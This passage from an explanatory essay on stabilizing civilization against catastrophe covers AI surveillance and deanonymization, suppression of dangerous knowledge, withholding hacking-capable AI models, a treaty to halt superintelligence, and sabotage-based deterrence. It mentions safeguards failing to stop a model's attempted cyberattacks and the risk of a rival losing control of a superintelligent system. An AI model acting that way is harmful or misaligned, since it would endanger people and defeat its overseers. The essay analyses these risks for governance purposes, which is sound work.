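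Freedom tags would expose far more than phone records do, so their effect would probably be larger. Bostrom suggests that people who believed everything they said was on the record might become more guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life could no longer rely on anonymity for protection. The loss of anonymity could also make the system less safe, because an officer who discovered that colleagues were abusing it would have to contact a journalist while wearing a tag that those colleagues could monitor.

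### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

Mass surveillance used to produce more material than anyone could examine. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, argues that AI makes mass spying possible, just as computers and networks made mass surveillance possible. AI can now, he writes, answer questions about video footage asked in ordinary language. In preventive policing, this could allow an authority to start looking for a new weapon as soon as it learned of it, without first training a special program, and to start looking for banned books just as quickly.

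AI can also identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used AI to summarize each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying this on a million accounts would cost a few million dollars.

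Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to identify than most because people who link to their real names are not trying to hide. A harder test used interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches. A skilled investigator would also have noticed the clues, but AI made looking for them cheaper.

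These results do not show that AI can detect a plotter. Every Hacker News user in the test had a real identity for the agent to find, but 999,999 people in a million have no plot to find. Lermen and colleagues note that when a true match is very unlikely to exist, any match their method proposes is probably false. Recent progress has made it much cheaper to watch and identify people, but has not removed the problem of false alarms.

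Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that few American laws limit what the government can do with AI, so some uses could be widely unpopular but legal. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance. After OpenAI signed a separate agreement with the Pentagon, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposed that developers track the risk of mass surveillance as they already track the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons. The post warned that the safeguards developers built would matter more than the wording of the contract.

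### Structured transparency

Safeguards can also be built into the surveillance system itself. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs, and giving each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need. This approach is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines it as enforcing rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One example in the paper is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

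They divide the task into five parts, which one could apply to the Panopticon as follows:

- Input privacy: computers analyze the footage without letting their operators see it.
- Output privacy: an alarm reveals a possible weapon at a certain address, but gives no clues about what else was going on in the room.
- Input verification: the system can prove that the footage came from a real tag and that nobody altered it.
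- Output verification: auditors can check that the approved program produced the alarm, without watching the footage themselves.
- Flow governance: nobody can open a feed or change the rules unless the agreed parties consent.

Mathematics, as well as law, can enforce the requirement for consent. For example, the key to a feed could be a large number *K*. A computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives *a* to a court and *b* to a human rights organization. The police get *K* − *a* − *b*, with the result wrapping around like the hours on a clock. Added the same way, the three numbers give *K*, but any two of them reveal nothing about it.

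Secure multi-party computation uses the same idea to calculate with hidden data. If three parties hold shares of two secret numbers, each can add up its own two shares. The three results then sum to the total of the secret numbers, although nobody has seen either one. More complicated calculations require the parties to exchange many more messages. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work directly on encrypted data, but Trask and colleagues note that it needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Using these methods on continuous video from billions of people would probably cost far more than $140 per person.

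Structured transparency could block many ordinary abuses. An officer could not look up a former partner, and a minister could not secretly search for everyone who had attended a protest, unless the other keyholders agreed. Someone who stole the encrypted footage could not view it. If an official replaced the weapon-detecting program with one that detected political meetings, an audit could reveal the change.

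Sharing control among several keyholders would not prevent them from colluding. Trask and colleagues suggest choosing groups that are unlikely to collude, such as privacy organizations in the case of data from household electricity meters. But a government that can appoint, bribe or threaten all the keyholders controls all the keys. This would be especially hard to prevent under a singleton, because no keyholder could live beyond its reach. Bostrom points out that the authorities in the Panopticon would not need to break codes, since they could watch what people type. Unless the keyholders were exempt from surveillance, anyone who gained access to their feeds could watch them enter their keys.

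Audits also wouldn't protect people if the law changed. If a legislature banned political meetings and the keyholders approved a program to look for them, the system could pass every audit because it would be following its rules. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools enforce whatever rules the designers choose, good or bad, and that one must always ask whose ideal the system serves.

A government may also be unwilling to accept an outside veto. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was part of a standoff with the Pentagon, and by early March 2026 the company faced possible designation as a supply-chain risk, which Windows on Theory said would be terrible. A government that treats a supplier's limits as a risk might well see an independent keyholder as one too.

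Even with willing governments, a veto can obstruct a response to a real emergency. If five keyholders must all consent and each has a 95 percent chance of being available in time, the system works only 77 percent of the time. If any three of the five are enough, it works 99.9 percent of the time, but then only three need to collude to misuse it.

### Surveillance and races between states

Watching individuals does little to stop a race between states, because the people doing the dangerous work are following their governments' orders. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a freedom tag might record an officer preparing to launch a missile, but the feed would go to the government that had ordered the launch. A race to superintelligence has the same problem if governments support the developers. Monitoring AI chips would be more relevant, since a rival state could use the results to check compliance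 with an agreement.

Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance could help indirectly, for instance by making arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. He finds it equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, it would make such dangers worse. Modern states were able to fight their bloodiest wars because they were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda, and better surveillance could make them better at all three. A government that could detect every draft dodger and protest organizer would find it easier to start and sustain a war.

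Sharing the feeds internationally would create other problems. Tags worn by submarine crews would reveal where the submarines were, and a state whose weapons were no longer hidden might fear a first strike. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, whose inspections could have helped the Americans choose targets. Tags worn by AI researchers would show each side how far the other had got, which could make a very close race more dangerous.

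States would therefore probably insist on exempting their armed forces, weapons laboratories and leading AI projects. These exemptions would make a worldwide system easier to agree on, but they would leave many of the people best able to cause a catastrophe unwatched.

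## Suppressing dangerous knowledge and technology

Surveillance is meant to catch people who already know how to cause a catastrophe. A government could instead try to keep people from learning how, or from getting the means. Strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge works only as long as nobody who has the secret reveals it and nobody else discovers it, though it sounds less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

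Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The definition is broad enough to include telling someone how a film ends. For stabilization, the information that matters is the kind that could help someone devastate civilization. A government might try to suppress any of four things:

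- An idea, such as the thought that splitting atoms could power a bomb. Bostrom points out that a general idea may be all a well-prepared developer needs, and that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
- A detailed method, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- The materials and equipment that the method requires.
- A finished tool, such as an AI model that can do the work for someone who does not understand it.

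Materials are usually the easiest to control because officials can count them and lock them up, while ideas are the hardest because one sentence can be enough to pass them on. People can copy an AI model like a document, but it can also perform tasks like a machine. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these powers if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

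Clumsy suppression can also make matters worse. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker who sees which one a government is trying to hide knows where to start looking. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. His example of a ban that backfired is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Why secrets get out

Scientists who read the same journals often reach the same next step at about the same time. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might be possible. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. Soviet spies later stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but Bostrom reports that the Soviet bomb program would have succeeded within another year or two without those secrets, so even perfect secrecy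 would probably not have delayed the Soviet bomb much beyond 1951.

A government would also struggle to explain a ban without revealing the reason for it, which was Szilard's dilemma in "easy nukes". A ban on a branch of science would face lawsuits and protests, and someone who thought the ban was foolish might publish the secret to prove it. Officials could hide their target by banning a much wider field, but that would also stop a lot of harmless research. Banning a single experiment would spare most of that research but reveal which experiment was dangerous.

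Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a further problem. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person with the rosiest view of it decides for everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories know a dangerous secret, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64 percent. For *N* laboratories that each have a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that the secret gets out is

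1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Laboratories | If each has a 1 percent chance | If each has a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

To bring the risk from 20 laboratories back to 5 percent, each would have to cut its chance of publishing to about 0.25 percent.

In this example, harm can occur even if no laboratory is selfish or reckless. Suppose publication would do harm, with a value of −1, and each laboratory estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. About 16 percent of laboratories will then believe that publication would do good. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake is 58 percent with five laboratories and 97 percent with 20.

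Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They could discuss the decision together first, although whether to share the evidence may itself be in dispute. They could also each set a higher bar for action, without any discussion. In one version of the model, the action is as likely to be good as bad, and its true value varies as much as people's errors in estimating it. Two people should then each act only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54. With four people, the bar rises to 1.

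A shared rule, such as a common review board, would replace 20 decisions with one. But the board could make the opposite mistake and suppress something valuable. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

The curse applies to bans as well as secrets. If 20 countries must all ratify a ban and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the ban again has a 64 percent chance of failing.

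### Secrecy in physics

Szilard began campaigning in earnest in early 1939, asking other physicists not to publish results that pointed toward a chain reaction. The campaign failed within months because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements that spring. Bostrom writes that some scientists wanted to publish their own work and others thought openness was sacred. Rotblat had separately vowed to keep silent, and he did so until the war began. He then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project.

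A second attempt in 1940 worked better. With Europe at war, American physicists agreed to let a committee hold back sensitive papers, and official secrecy soon reinforced the agreement. The papers announcing the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941, did not appear until 1946. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

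After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which all information about designing and making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is classified wherever it comes from unless officials declassify it. American scientists worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and it stayed out of print for more than 25 years. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a political magazine, pieced it together. They accepted that publishing it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought that secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

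In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing the article, and the order held for about six months. In September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. The law could punish people who leaked documents, but it could do little to stop outsiders who could work out the idea for themselves.

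Publishing the idea behind hydrogen bombs did not put them within everyone's reach, because the materials are still very hard to produce and controls on them kept working. In the "easy nukes" scenario, where the materials are a battery and some glass, the same leak would have been fatal.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the key details out of the teams' papers. The journals held the papers for several months while officials tried and failed to find a workable way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind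 after reading revised versions. The journals had published both papers by the end of June.

Bostrom thinks this attempt may have backfired, because the argument drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He describes scientific self-censorship in general as apparently half-hearted and ineffective. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another or post the paper on a personal website. But he adds that a completely successful attempt might leave no trace in the public record. The known cases therefore probably understate how effective secrecy is, by an unknown amount.

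### Mirror life

Some scientists are now trying to stop a technology before anyone has it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts a December 2024 warning by 38 scientists that such organisms could endanger other living things. One fear is that immune systems would not recognize mirror bacteria well enough to fight them.

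Campaigners against creating mirror life have been open about its danger. Their openness carries little immediate risk because nobody could act on the warning soon. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Being open lets the campaigners explain why they want a ban, but a patient member of the apocalyptic residual could also learn from them which technology to wait for.

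Restraint on mirror-life research is still mostly voluntary. A US policy of July 2026 refuses federal funding for it, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a September article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article adds that no government had yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagreed about a ban. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so a ban on all mirror chemistry would sacrifice that potential. A ban on mirror organisms alone would let chemists continue developing many of their parts.

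A ban also needs a way to catch violators. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. That would help inspectors, but only after somebody had made the organism. The campaign has held for two years, which is weak evidence that it will last, because nobody has yet had the ability to break it.

### Withholding AI models

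AI companies face a similar choice with finished tools. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the model would not extend what freely available AI could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports models' scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

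| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. A model that understands code well can work out much of what the removed documents contained.

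Filtering still has an advantage over training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, but would have to teach it any skill it never learned. When British and American government evaluators tested the previous model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But it was less capable than the strongest American models, reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for those models.

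DeepSeek's score shows how little one company can achieve alone. Even if Moonshot had removed all hacking skill from its model, an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek's instead.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organizations received it, so that they could secure their software. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

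The strictest limit therefore lasted about two months, during which defenders had a powerful tool that most attackers lacked. That is more than the bird flu episode achieved. Anthropic can still tighten the safeguards because it runs the model on computers it controls, but it cannot restrict what other companies build. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

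### What suppression costs

The most obvious drawback of suppressing knowledge is losing the good it would have done. In the 1970s and 1980s, several US agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption, which Bostrom lists among the failures of secrecy. The failure was fortunate, because strong encryption now protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages all over the world. The officials had a real security concern, but they could not foresee most of the uses they would have prevented.

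Suppression can also stop research that would protect people. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars funding for mirror life, mainly concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives viruses and other agents more harmful properties. It states that the possible benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do it anywhere. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer laboratories and training instead.

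Early signs suggest that the critics are right to worry about where such a policy draws its lines. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so cautious researchers may avoid even permitted work that comes close to the restrictions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too loose or too strict. The policy does not yet cover privately funded laboratories, which can carry on. It therefore restrains public research much more than it restrains anyone determined to do harm.

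Secrecy also creates a political problem, because outsiders cannot check reasons that are themselves secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to classified information is the main source of power for many officials. This gives them a motive to find secrets necessary, and people without access cannot tell whether a secret prevents a catastrophe or hides a mistake. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, made the same complaint about nuclear policy.

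A government could let independent reviewers see the evidence, but each reviewer is another person who could publish it. If 10 reviewers joined the 20 laboratories, and each reviewer had the same 5 percent chance of publishing as each laboratory, the risk of a leak would rise from 64 to 79 percent. Reviewers with security training would presumably be less likely to publish. Still, sharing a secret with fewer people makes it safer but also makes officials harder to hold to account.

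### When a stopgap is worth having

Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because even information that never leaks can be discovered again. History supports this. Voluntary silence about fission lasted months at first and then several years under wartime secrecy, the hydrogen bomb's mechanism stayed out of print for almost three decades, and the bird flu details were withheld for about half a year. But a delay can be valuable if something better is on the way. Bostrom notes that even one month could matter if a technology carries a significant risk each month until a defense is in use. If the risk is 2 percent a month, shortening the undefended period by three months would avoid a risk of about 6 percent.

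A secret is more likely to last until a defense is ready if few people hold it and the defense comes soon. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing each year. The chance that *N* laboratories keep the secret for *T* years is then 0.95<sup>*NT*</sup>. Three laboratories have an 86 percent chance of keeping it for one year, and 20 have a 36 percent chance. If the defense is five years away, the 20 laboratories have less than a 1 percent chance of keeping the secret until then. All these figures would be lower if someone else could rediscover it. A government is in a much better position if it learns of a discovery early, while only a few people know it.

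The delay must also be longer for attackers than for defenders. If a secret holds attackers back for a year but also delays the people designing vaccines or software fixes by nine months, it gains only three months. Advocates of openness argue that publication lets more people work on countermeasures. This argument is strong when the defenders are numerous and scattered, but weaker when a few organizations can do most of the work. Anthropic could give its model to selected organizations first because it knew which ones maintained important software. With bird flu, officials found no practical way to share the details with the right scientists while keeping them from everyone else.

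Some dangers may have no technical defense. A stopgap could still be useful against them if it gave governments time to control the materials or, where the materials are common, to set up monitoring that would otherwise come too late. But a monitoring system would take many years to build. If it took five years and only three laboratories knew the secret, there would be a 46 percent chance that all three would keep it that long.

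## Halting superintelligence by treaty or by threat of sabotage

A secret is hard to contain when people can act on it with common materials. Superintelligence may be easier to stop for now, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips, which officials can count. In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, based a draft treaty on this fact.

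In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They would not wait for clearer signs of danger, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and think developers are not on track to learn how to align a superintelligence before someone builds one.

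### How the treaty would work

The treaty would limit the size of AI training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The limit on further training of a finished model would be lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

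Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

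An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do a small run without permission, but a banned one would take years.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. A technical body under it would carry out inspections and update the limits. A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to hand over the code, the data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and the technical body could pause it. Each country would also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, so neither would have to rely on the shared inspectors.

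The treaty would also restrict research that could lead toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, such as work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, or ways to spread a training run over many places. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to detect forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work.

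A country suspected of cheating would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Signatories could also act against outsiders. If nothing else worked, or in an emergency, they could launch cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the work stopped.

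Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting the halt. They suggest waiting until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

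### Why it bans research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". But an AI's abilities depend on how well its developers use computation as well as on how much they use, so a limit on computation alone would not stop progress. They cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. What takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would then take 10<sup>22</sup> after

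log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By that time, 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At the same rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so a year or two later governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

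Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would be useless.

Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This newer figure is higher than the one from Ho and colleagues, who estimated the computation needed to train a model to a given level at predicting text. But the cost of using a model also reflects cheaper chips and more efficient ways to run models, so its fall is only weak evidence that training computation is falling as fast. If training computation were falling at that rate, the 4.2 years would shrink to 1.8.

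### What could undermine the treaty

The treaty may already be harder to enforce than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that if someone trained a model that could largely automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive controls. Coding agents already do a lot of work for AI developers. The checks on research assume that forbidden work needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk to an inspector. If AI agents could do most of that work, a small group of loyal staff might be able to do the rest.

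The Council's unanimity rule is another weakness, because the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The quarrel over the veto in the Baruch Plan was about the same problem. The draft partly addresses this by letting each country use its own intelligence agencies and, in an emergency, act on its own. Ultimately, the United States and China would each comply because of what the other might do if it didn't.

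### Deterrence by sabotage

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centers on threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium without a reliable way to verify it, and they expect that a state's project to dominate the world with AI would provoke a hostile response.

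They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system altogether. The government would therefore spy on the project and, if it looked threatening enough, interfere in increasingly severe ways:

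- covertly degrade the rival's training runs;
- openly attack its data centers with cyberweapons;
- physically destroy data centers or their power supply;
- threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think a crude version of MAIM already exists, and they want to make it more predictable. States would discuss in advance what they would tolerate and how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

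In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that a state practicing MAIM disrupts a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

Sabotage could prevent a war. In the earlier model of a government deciding whether to attack, let enmity be 0.8 and the expected payoff from war be 0.3. If the government thinks its rival has a 90 percent chance of achieving dominance, the expected payoff from waiting is only 0.28, so it attacks. If sabotage would halve the rival's chance, the expected payoff rises to 0.64 before accounting for retaliation, so sabotage is better than war as long as the expected loss from retaliation is less than 0.34.

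But if the rival protects its data centers so well that sabotage no longer works, war becomes the better option again. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM will depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which is hard to combine with this advice because a laboratory that foreign spies can enter may be open to other thieves too.

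### Would the threats work?

A state can avoid a forbidden step only if it has some idea what the step is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who also worked on the treaty, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this line is dangerously late. If a recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals might have no time to respond. Developers could also automate their research gradually, so no single step would seem to justify an attack.

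Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid.

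Their example shows that a vague threat can deter an obviously extreme act. The example is less helpful for AI research, where each step toward automation also has ordinary commercial benefits. AI researchers disagree about red lines. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

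Rivals also need to be able to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticizes MAIM on these grounds, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something other than sabotage, but that would be closer to blackmail and more likely to start a war.

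In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that a victim may not know who attacked it. This would be a serious problem for a scheme based on retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage delays a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. However, they also want states to use early attacks to show rivals that they have gone too far, and anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send that message.

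The most damaging criticism is that sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one made before an attack. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both kept going. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* considers the basic threat not credible without nuclear weapons.

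Hendrycks and Khoja respond that delays are still useful because they would give states time to negotiate, make reckless methods less attractive and force a determined rival to spend money on protection. This is true, but deterring the project altogether would be a greater benefit. A delay of a few months would matter most if governments had an agreement ready to sign.

Rivals also have to believe the threat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously enough to risk war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

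Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on these doubts, assuming that the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a world war, is about 17 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that disaster could be almost as likely as success.

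Abecassis suggests moving the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. The treaty's limits could serve as that line, because inspectors can find a hall full of unregistered chips far more easily than they can tell how much of a company's research is automated. The threat of sabotage would help enforce the treaty between its two most powerful members. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to verified agreements. The two plans therefore seem to work better together than alone.

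### Bostrom's case against a long halt

Bostrom (2026), who helped to name conditional stabilization ten years earlier, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a long halt could do people alive today far more harm than good. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

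His model is "person-affecting": it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. An aligned superintelligence would give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40.

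Waiting is a third option, because safety research could reduce the risk. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this is negative. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years.

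| Launch | Risk of catastrophe at launch | People alive today who live to see it | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| After 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 429 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

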